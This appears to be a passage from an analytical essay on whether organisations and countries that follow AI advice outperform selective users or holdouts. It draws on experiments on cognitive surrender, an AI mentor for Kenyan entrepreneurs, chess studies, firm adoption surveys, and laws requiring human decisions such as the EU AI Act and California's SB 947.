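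In another exercise that month, students had to devise an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The AI never mentioned Taiwan, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems can't reason their way to possibilities without precedent. However, the students didn't mention Taiwan either, and the scenario gave no hint of it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. The exercise shows that the AI failed to help the students, but it doesn't show that human judgement is better than the AI's.

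Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o. Newer models may account for resource limits that Donovan missed, though that could make people even more willing to accept a plan without checking it. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before consulting AI and letting officers see models fail in training. Thinking first would give a staff its own answer to compare with the AI's.

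Good judgement sometimes means letting a machine work without intervening. Kahn describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick of an F/A-18 fighter during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The computer flies the aircraft, while the pilots monitor the launch and remain responsible for it. The Navy could decide on this division of labour in advance because catapult launches are all much alike.

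Some military writers doubt that people can keep control in faster and less regular situations. According to an article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, commanders who try to make timely decisions in such situations will at best maintain an illusion of control. If that is right, a group may believe it is using advice selectively when it is following nearly all of it.

### AI as a normal technology

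The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the case for human control from armies to whole economies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, with people and organisations in charge throughout.

They separate the invention of a method from the building of useful products and from the changes in habits, organisations and laws that let people benefit from them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. By one estimate, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August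 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The healthcare software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help because by then the doctor has already spotted the condition. A hospital that followed the tool without question would have done worse than the company's tests suggested, which gives other hospitals a good reason to wait.

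Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to design AI systems so that humans can control them. In the future they describe, controlling AI makes up a growing share of human work, and regulators restrict the use of AI where errors could do great harm. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, for example, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) goes further, claiming that people can control AI systems without aligning them and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

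The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from researchers who expect much faster change, rejects the claims that adoption will be slow and that AI can be controlled without being aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that competition in law and scientific research can turn gains from AI into arms races that don't ultimately benefit society, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In May 2026 they also pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A new company built around AI advice may also avoid that process, because it has no old habits to change.

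### How large an edge would overturn the view

In the earlier model's terms, this view assumes that selective users get most of the gain from AI advice (*g*) with a fraction of the cost (*c*), while unquestioning followers bear the full cost, including lost skills and exposure to manipulation. The followers' competitive edge (*E*) over a careful rival is then small, and could be negative if the rival knows how to mislead the followers' adviser. If adoption is slow, any edge also takes years to appear, which gives the rival time to respond.

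Suppose Northway and Calder both use advice selectively, with *g* = 5 and *c* = 3. Each ends with 52. If Northway starts following all advice, its cost rises to 15 and it ends with 40 plus what it takes from Calder, so it gains from the change only if it takes more than 12. Beating a company that ignores AI would be little evidence that it can do this. If following all advice also saved Northway 10 more than selective use does, it would need to take only slightly more than 2.

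That extra saving depends on how much machines still get wrong, which is the weakest point of this view. Lindsay recounts that early AI could calculate but was poor at recognising images or translating text, and that machine learning later did both well. In 2023, he still described AI as automated prediction that covered only part of a decision. Kahn notes that by September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard at an international university programming contest.

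In May 2026 Google said that a few dozen AI agents had built an entire operating system for $916.92, without human correction during the final run. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the instructions ran to thousands of lines, that simple operating systems are common student projects, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the result as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. That assessment carries some weight coming from them, but building software to a long specification is very different from deciding whether to fight a war.

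Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit set by chance and the available data. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the faster scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans have reached that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve their own design.

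Machines beating people at forecasting would be weaker evidence against Goldfarb and Lindsay's view, since they already expect machines to take over much of prediction. To test their view, researchers could run many wargames in which one team has to carry out its AI adviser's plan, another may overrule its adviser, and both face opponents who are free to feed the advisers false data. If the teams that could overrule their adviser did no better, that would be strong evidence against the view.

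Northway could run a simpler test by choosing at random which of its managers' objections to act on. If the company did just as well when it ignored the objections, even on its most unusual contracts, the managers' judgement would no longer be an advantage.

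## Do those who follow AI advice outperform those who do not?

Two studies from before the era of chatbots come close to the test that Northway could run on its managers' objections. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) examined firms that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the scores but could still hire someone who had done worse. The managers who made the most exceptions hired employees who left sooner. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer where staff could overrule a software tool's stock recommendations. Overruling the tool reduced profits on average, though it raised them for products whose sales were still growing.

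That exception fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's view, because a new product has a short sales record and staff may know things that the record doesn't show. Otherwise, those who followed the advice did better in both studies. However, both studies involve narrow statistical tools, and managers in the hiring study chose how often to overrule the test, so those who overruled it most may have been worse managers in other ways.

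Both studies measured the effect of acting on advice. Many trials instead compare people who have an AI adviser with people who don't, which measures the effect of having advice. If such a trial finds no benefit, the advice may have been bad, or people may have ignored it or followed the wrong parts. Northway and Calder both have the adviser, so they can learn little from such a trial unless the researchers also recorded what people did with the advice.

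### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, recorded both. They gave people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

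People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could consult a chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These last two figures include the puzzles on which they never consulted it, nearly half of the total. When they did consult it, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% among those who worked alone.

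### How reliable an adviser has to be

Shaw and Nave summarise the result as a gain of 25 percentage points when the AI was right and a loss of 15 when it was wrong. From these numbers one can work out how reliable the chatbot has to be for access to it to help. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, the gain and the loss balance when

25 × *p* = 15 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 15/40, or 37.5%. The unrounded changes are 25.2 and 14.3 points, which give 36.2%. An adviser that is wrong more often than not could therefore still improve people's results. This is possible because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so a wrong answer from the chatbot often did no extra damage.

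The calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes fall on easy and hard questions alike, and that people would trust a chatbot that was right 40% of the time as much as one that was right half the time. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which greatly affects the result. If a mistake caused by bad advice did ten times as much harm as a mistake prevented by good advice would have done, the break-even point would be 150/175, or about 86%.

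The 37.5% figure applies to people who can consult an adviser when they like. Someone who always follows the chatbot would be right exactly as often as it is, and would beat people working alone once it was right more than 45.8% of the time. Refusing the advice does best when the chatbot is right less than about 36% of the time, the participants' own mixture of consulting and ignoring it does best between 36 and 52%, and always following it does best above 52%. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, the participants' approach would solve about 67% of the puzzles and always following it would solve 90%.

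People can learn to be more selective. In a third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They also solved more of the puzzles on their own (64%), so the chatbot had to be more reliable to be worth consulting. By the same arithmetic, refusal does best up to a reliability of about 53%, selective use between 53 and 71%, and full adherence above 71%. The range in which selective use does best therefore shifted upwards but hardly widened.

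Some participants are more like Northway and Calder, because they had the same chatbot but differed in how much they used it. Shaw and Nave separated people who consulted it at least twice from those who consulted it once or never. The last column of the table shows how reliable the chatbot would have to be for the regular users to do as well as the others.

| Condition | Rarely or never consulted the AI | Regular users, AI right | Regular users, AI wrong | Break-even reliability |
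|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 51.5% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 52% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 34.0% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 37% |
| No pay or feedback | 44.7% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 36% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.6% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 54% |

The first two rows come from a second experiment, with 485 people. With only 30 seconds per puzzle, regular users still solved 71% when the chatbot was right, far more than the others solved without a time limit. A group in a fast contest might therefore benefit from an adviser that would mislead it if it had time to think.

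The numbers are rough, though. The conditions in the first and third rows were nearly identical, yet their break-even points differ by about as much as the break-even points with and without a time limit. People also chose how much to use the chatbot. In the second experiment, the two types had almost the same scores on a short reasoning test, but the regular users trusted AI more and were less inclined towards effortful thinking.

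The researchers had to instruct their AI system to get these puzzles wrong because a current system would rarely do so otherwise. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about people. They don't show how often an adviser would be right about which customer Northway should drop, and its directors would need to know that before using any of these thresholds.

### Why selective users reject the wrong advice

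People may stop checking an AI adviser as it improves. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés using better or worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and improved their skills. If a company buys an excellent AI adviser and keeps a manager to review its advice, the manager may therefore barely check it.

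People who do pay attention can still combine the advice badly with what they already know. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher Alex Moehring says that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. Suppose Calder's finance manager initially gives a customer a 50% chance of defaulting, then reads a report that the customer has been paying its suppliers late and raises the chance to 70%. The AI system has used the same report and also gives 70%. If the manager treats the two judgements as independent, the odds of default become (7/3)² to 1, a probability of about 84%. But both judgements rest on the same report, so the answer should still be 70%. Moehring suggests training AI systems to concentrate on information that their users are not already considering.

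A company can also do worse when its staff use AI inconsistently than when all of them use it or none do. Liu and Sinchaisri model an employer that recommends a decision to staff who sometimes check it against a personal AI assistant. The employer can predict the assistant's answer and adjust its recommendation to offset that answer, but it doesn't know who will check. If everyone checks, or nobody does, the employer can steer the staff exactly to its target.

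When staff consult the assistant only some of the time, the employer has to compromise on the guidance it gives them. Suppose staff give equal weight to the employer, the assistant and their own judgement, and the assistant suggests a price £300 away from the employer's target. The employer's loss is greatest when staff consult the assistant 60% of the time, and their prices then typically miss the target by about £60. Missing the target is a loss only if the target was right, but the risk gives companies a reason to decide which adviser their staff should use and to tell them.

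### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya, who were randomly assigned to a group with access to a GPT-4 mentor or to a control group. The first group could ask the mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the control group received a standard business guide, according to ICTworks (2024).

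Otis and colleagues could not detect any average effect of the AI mentor on revenue or profit. But they found that entrepreneurs who had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the mentor, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were of equal size, the average gain would be roughly 2.5%, which would be hard to detect among a few hundred businesses whose sales vary from month to month.

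The difference seemed to come from which advice the entrepreneurs chose to act on, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. For example, a shopkeeper might receive five sensible suggestions, only two of which suit her shop. A good manager may recognise those two, while a struggling one might cut prices because that is the easiest suggestion to carry out.

In an experiment in Kenya, weaker entrepreneurs ended up worse off with access to an AI mentor, whereas Amodei worries that poor decision-makers will refuse AI's help. The entrepreneurs might have done better by following all of the mentor's advice or none of it, but the experiment can't show which, because it assigned only access and let everyone choose which advice to follow.

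The results also suggest that the gap in sales between rivals can widen when they have the same adviser. Suppose a strong shop sells 120 a week and a weak one sells 80, so the strong shop sells one and a half times as much. If the strong shop's sales rose 15% and the weak shop's fell 10%, they would sell 138 and 72, and the strong shop would sell almost twice as much. But the overall results don't show whether strong businesses took customers from their neighbours or found new ones, so we can't use them to separate the competitive edge, *E*, from a business's own gain, *g*.

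GPT-4 is now several generations old. A newer model would probably give better advice and might gather more information about each business first. This could help weaker entrepreneurs by giving them fewer bad suggestions. It would help less if they mainly struggled to tell which good suggestions suited their business.

### What happens after the advice stops

Following a recommendation changes the decisions a person faces next, and the adviser may not be available for those. Chess is well suited for studying this because chess programs, called engines, play far better than people and can assess every move.

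For *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments as critical. They played the remaining games without help.

Seeing the best move helped players at that moment, but in the moves that followed they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to players putting in less effort, which left them unprepared to continue alone. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant as saying, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Players who received only a hint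 improved less at the critical moment but also played better afterwards.

Players did better with either hints or explicit moves than with no help, and even expert players, who used hints best, benefited more from seeing the move. For them, hints provided over 70% of the benefit of explicit moves. Less experienced players benefited less from hints. The uncharted waters effect arises only when the advice stops, so a player who could follow an engine on every move would never experience it, while a group that follows advice now and then would experience it often.

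*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Saumik Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) identifies another problem with occasional advice. A chess engine recommends the move that is best if the player then continues perfectly, which most players won't do. Suppose a sharp move wins 90% of games if an engine plays the rest and 40% if an ordinary player does, while a quiet move wins 70% with the engine and 60% with the ordinary player. The engine recommends the sharp move, which is right for a player who will follow its advice to the end, but a player who will continue alone should choose the quiet one.

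To find moves that suit particular players, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games. It predicts how someone of a given strength will play and how likely they are to win. They simulated a single recommendation in each of 500,000 positions across five skill levels. At every level, simulated players won more often with moves chosen to suit them than with the engine's moves. The difference was over 2% for the weakest players and about 0.3% for the strongest.

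The engine's moves did better than the tailored moves when advice was frequent. The tailored moves kept their advantage for the weakest players even when the AI chose half of the moves, but lost it for the strongest players once the AI chose more than about 5% of them.

A study with 20 human players and 600 games partly confirmed this. Among players rated below 2000, which includes most club players, the tailored move led to significantly better results than the engine's move, by more than 35% for the weakest. The strongest players did about equally well with either. These differences are much larger than players would see in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions where they expected the tailored move to help by at least 20%. Players also began each game after the recommended move, so they could not reject it.

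Companies may face the same problem when an adviser's recommendations form a plan. Suppose the adviser tells Calder to drop its largest customer and bid aggressively for three smaller ones. If Calder drops the customer but then bids cautiously, it could do worse than if it had ignored the plan. An adviser that expected Calder's caution might have recommended keeping the customer. A selective user therefore needs an adviser that allows for selective use. If both groups use an adviser built for full adherence, the comparison will favour the group that follows all of its advice.

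### How the human part in chess shrank

In a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, people could team up with machines. For a time, these teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone (Shoresh and Loewenstein, *Modeling the Centaur*, 2024).

In chess contests that allow AI, people now contribute less chess skill. Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities* describes a study of official tournaments, including formats in which AI supports a player or plays entirely for them. The researchers found that AI replaces people's ability to play chess, but people still contribute by adjusting the machine and using it creatively. Engines have also become much stronger since 2008, so a player who overrules one today is more likely to spoil a good move than to correct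 a bad one.

The history of chess should worry a holdout that relies on evidence that people and machines do best together, even though chess suits machines much better than freight or war does. Such evidence can become outdated within a few years. Calder could be right to overrule its adviser this year but wrong to do so in 2030, even if its managers are no worse at their jobs by then.

### When to follow, select or refuse

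Following all of an adviser's advice works best when the adviser is clearly more reliable than the people it advises, its mistakes do no more harm than theirs, and it can advise on every step. Stocking established products and playing chess with an engine throughout both come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Following advice selectively works better when people know something the adviser doesn't, as the retailer's staff seem to have done with growing products, or when they quickly find out which advice was wrong.

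Refusing AI advice works best when the AI is less reliable than people's own judgment, when its rare mistakes could be ruinous, or when people tend to choose the wrong parts of its advice. The weaker Kenyan businesses may have chosen the wrong parts. Their stronger competitors had the same AI mentor and may have gained from it, so the best policy depends on the user as well as the AI.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, selective use did best only within a fairly narrow range of adviser reliability, about 16 to 18 percentage points wide. An adviser that keeps improving could pass through that range quickly. But the participants were solving general puzzles and had no special knowledge. Experienced staff who could recognise most of an adviser's mistakes would benefit from selective use for longer.

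### From individuals and firms to societies

None of these studies set a group that followed AI advice against a group that did not, so they mostly measure a person's or firm's own gain. Even in Narayanan and colleagues' chess study with human participants, the opponent was a computer model that imitated a human player, not a rival who had turned down the same advice.

Advice that improves each member's decisions can make a group's decisions worse. Suppose five directors vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right 68% of the time. If all five instead follow an adviser that is right 65% of the time, each director is right more often, but they all vote the same way, so the board is right only 65% of the time.

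The larger a group is, the more accuracy it can lose when everyone follows one adviser. A majority of 101 independent voters, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. Real voters read the same news and share many prejudices, so a society would lose much less accuracy by following one adviser than a group of independent voters would. An experiment that tests people one at a time can't detect this loss.

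Societies also get slower feedback than the participants whom Shaw and Nave told immediately whether each answer was right. A government that follows advice on pensions may wait thirty years to learn whether the advice was good. The evidence therefore applies best to decisions that a state makes thousands of times, such as which tax returns to audit, and least well to the rare decisions that might decide a contest between countries.

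Averages can mislead a rival country too. If a country adopted an adviser with effects like those of the Kenyan mentor, its total output might barely change while its best firms grew by 15%. A rival that looked only at national output would see no reason to respond, though its own exporters might already be losing customers to those firms.

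## Can a group hold out, alone or by agreement?

Calder can respond only to what it believes Northway is doing, and companies are often badly wrong about their rivals. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when someone corrects those beliefs. The experiment was part of the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees, and about 3,080 firms answered the experiment's questions in early 2025.

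### Do firms copy their rivals?

Each firm first estimated what share of companies in its sector and size class were using AI or robots. A randomly chosen half then saw the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. Finally, every firm predicted how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and reported its own plans.

Among firms that saw no figures, 93% guessed too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the actual share. Seeing the actual share raised firms' forecasts for 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4% of competitors, and raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%.

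Firms' plans to use AI barely changed. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 percentage points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2, but neither change was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the data are compatible with a rise of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that these shares had less room to rise because about half of the firms already planned to use AI, and that firms may be wary of copying rivals who are mostly still experimenting. The figure that firms saw also combined AI with robots, so a factory owner may have taken it as news about robots.

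A later experiment that covered only AI did find an effect. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries and told half of them how many similar firms had invested in AI, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms planned to spend 10.1% of their next year's investment on AI, compared with 8.3% among the rest. Firms raised AI's share of their planned investment by 0.57 percentage points for each extra percentage point of domestic competitors they expected to invest in AI. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

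These results give some evidence about which game firms are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, Northway gains 10 by following AI advice whether or not Calder does, so news about Calder shouldn't change its plans. Firms that invest more when they hear that rivals are investing behave more like players in an assurance game, where restraint can last if each side expects it of the other.

But a firm may also copy its rivals because their choices suggest that the technology works, rather than because competition forces it to. The evidence from the two experiments is tentative and conflicting. In Italy, the effect on plans for robots was, if anything, larger in markets with a few dominant firms, where competition should matter less. In the 12-country experiment, the effect of domestic rivals was stronger in less concentrated markets, as one would expect if firms feared falling behind. Cullen and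 colleagues also cite Abebe and colleagues' (2025) experiment on management training in Ethiopia, where firms didn't feel threatened by competition.

The Italian results give a rough idea of how far copying could spread. Each extra percentage point of expected adoption by competitors raised a firm's own chance of planning to use robots by 0.7 points. If that response repeated across an industry, 10 points of new adopters would prompt 7 more, who would prompt 5 more, and so on, until adoption levelled off at about 34 points in total. This assumes that firms notice each round of adoption and react to it in the same way. Even then, pressure from rivals would be strong, but many firms could still decline.

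Both experiments measured plans, and firms don't always carry out their plans. *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), the Italian study, registered a follow-up survey about 12 months after the first and a check against administrative records. American firms' plans have so far been a fair guide to their actual use of AI. About 9% of them planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026).

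However, neither experiment tested whether firms acted on AI recommendations. The experiments show that firms may buy AI because their rivals do, but not that rivals force them to follow its advice.

### How many firms still do without AI

If competition left firms no choice, AI should be spreading quickly among them. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". EIG, an American research organisation, reports that use by that definition rose from 4.6% of firms at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17.3%. Most of that jump must come from the new wording, which also counts firms that use AI for marketing or accounts.

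Under the new wording, use rose to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2029.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% in each size group below 50. The share of firms that use AI therefore understates the share of employees who work for one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Later figures may be harder to compare because the Bureau changed the question again on 19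 October 2026. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

Surveys of senior executives produce much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. A rival that does without AI is at little disadvantage against firms like these, at least for now. But the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

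So roughly three-quarters of American businesses operate without AI almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. This is evidence against the idea that every firm must adopt AI at once, but it is less informative about Northway and Calder. The survey leaves out firms that have closed, and many of the businesses that don't use AI, such as barbershops, don't compete with anyone who relies on it. The survey also doesn't measure adherence, which could be rising much faster or slower than use.

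### Countries that held out in the past

A country has more freedom than a company to do things its own way, because it can tax, regulate and close its borders. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that how much freedom one finds depends on the scale one studies. A historian who studies one factory or one invention will see people making real choices. Over centuries and between rival states, however, military and economic competition rules out many of those choices, because societies that choose less effective technologies lose wars and markets to those that choose more effective ones. The survivors end up with similar technology even if most of their people would have preferred something else.

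A group can hold out for a long time if it has no strong rival, but it may then have to change almost everything within a generation. Japan's rulers shut out most foreign trade in the 1630s and let gun-making decline during the long peace that followed. For two centuries, no nearby power was in a position to take advantage of this. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its army on Western lines, and by 1873 it was conscripting commoners, which ended the samurai's privileged place in war.

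The argument has limits. The fact that a technology spread doesn't show that it had to. States also face competitive pressure only over choices that make a large difference to their strength. Nearly every country has agreed to give up chemical weapons, which are of limited use against a prepared army, and many countries that could build nuclear weapons rely on an ally's instead. Refusing AI advice could be more like giving up chemical weapons or more like giving up guns, depending on how large the competitive edge, *E*, is.

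Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and international politics, gives a more specific account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the rise of great powers depended on how widely they spread technologies with many uses, rather than on inventions and the new industries built on them, which many historians have credited. In his account, this spread depended on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine-based manufacturing through one industry after another.

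If Ding is right, a country that has excellent AI but won't use it could fall far behind one that has equal access and uses it everywhere. But his evidence is about adopting technologies such as the machine tools of the 1890s, which didn't give advice. A country could install AI in every office and still train its officials to reject bad advice. The transitions Ding studied also took decades, and a similar pace would give a holdout time to reconsider. And Britain stayed independent and became much richer after the United States overtook it.

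If firms react to domestic rivals and ignore foreign ones, as the 12-country experiment suggests, a government could restrain all its own firms at once and hear few complaints from them about foreign competitors. For the same reason, a country could fall behind while its firms felt little pressure to catch up.

### Laws that require a human decision

Calder would not have to hold out alone if a law bound Northway too. Several recent laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, but none of them limits how much AI advice an organisation may follow.

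The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The act includes a warning about automation bias, but it doesn't generally require anyone to review each recommendation before acting on it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

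These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The act binds companies outside the EU if they sell such systems there or if people there use the systems' output, so a rival can't avoid it simply by moving its headquarters abroad. It doesn't cover military uses. Regulators can demand documents and logs, and breaking the oversight rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A log can show that a manager clicked "approve", but not whether the manager thought about it first. Northway and Calder would have to do little to comply, because advice about prices, routes and customers isn't high-risk. The act would apply only when they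 used AI to hire, dismiss or monitor drivers.

California's law is narrower and more precise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947) on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone (GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must drop the system's output if that person can't confirm it or finds it misleading. The law binds nearly all employers in the state, including public bodies, but a union contract can waive it under certain conditions.

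Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would also have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and would have protected independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Other laws he signed in 2026 apply the same idea to health care and legal work. One stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another stops lawyers from handing core work over to AI entirely, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

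An employer that relied primarily on a system to dismiss a worker must tell the worker so in writing, and the worker can then ask for a description of the data the system used. If someone shows in court that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof is sensible because the employer holds the evidence. But the law never defines "primarily relies", as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. An employer that decides the AI's score was only one factor doesn't have to send the notice, and the worker may never learn that there was a score.

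The required check may also be weak. Suppose Northway's system recommends dismissing a driver for late deliveries. The reviewer may corroborate this with the same delivery records that the system used. If the records are wrong, perhaps because they omit a road closure, the person and the system will make the same mistake. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as a conversation with the driver's supervisor, to provide a second opinion. The law allows such evidence but doesn't require it.

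The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review of a dismissal took two hours of a manager's time and cost $120, an employer that cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of paying was below 24%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping it riskier. A rival in a state without such a law would save the $120, but few companies win or lose customers over that cost.

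The United States and China made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. This was a political statement rather than a treaty. It provides for no inspections and doesn't bind Russia or any other nuclear power. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. A channel could help them explain an accident to each other, but neither side could use it to inspect the other's command system.

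A government gives up little by obeying the statement, because it would gain almost nothing by letting a machine start a nuclear war unaided. The statement's main weakness is that it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the advice behind that decision. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, with an AI system assessing the warning and listing the options. If he always chose the first option on the list, his country would still be obeying the statement.

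In all three cases, governments have required a human decision where a rival not bound by the rule would gain little from doing without one. They have been much less willing to require one where the advantage might be large. The EU excluded military uses, and California exempted automated systems that a company needs to fulfil a federal defence contract.

### Why adherence is hard to verify

Rivals could in principle agree not to follow AI advice where it gives a large advantage, but each would want proof that the other was keeping the agreement. The calls in 2026 to slow AI development concern how quickly companies build AI, not whether people follow its advice. An agreement to slow development would give inspectors something physical to check, because training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity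 as a city.

Taking advice leaves much less evidence for an inspector to find. A director of Northway could describe a contract to an AI system on her own phone during lunch, then argue for its recommendation that afternoon as though it were her idea. The minutes would record the board's discussion and vote, but not the AI's part in them. Even if an inspector found the conversation on her phone, it would show only that she had asked for advice. To measure adherence, the inspector would also have to know what she would have decided without it. Psychologists learn this by recording people's answers before showing them the advice, but few boards would agree to write down a decision before every consultation.

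A manager's signature isn't much help either in telling whether she checked a recommendation. If she approves 98 of the system's 100 recommendations, she may have checked each one and found 98 good, or she may have read none and rejected two for show. A rule requiring her to reject at least ten would make matters worse, because she could reject ten trivial recommendations and follow the rest. The time she takes is slightly better evidence, since approving 200 recommendations in an hour leaves an average of 18 seconds for each.

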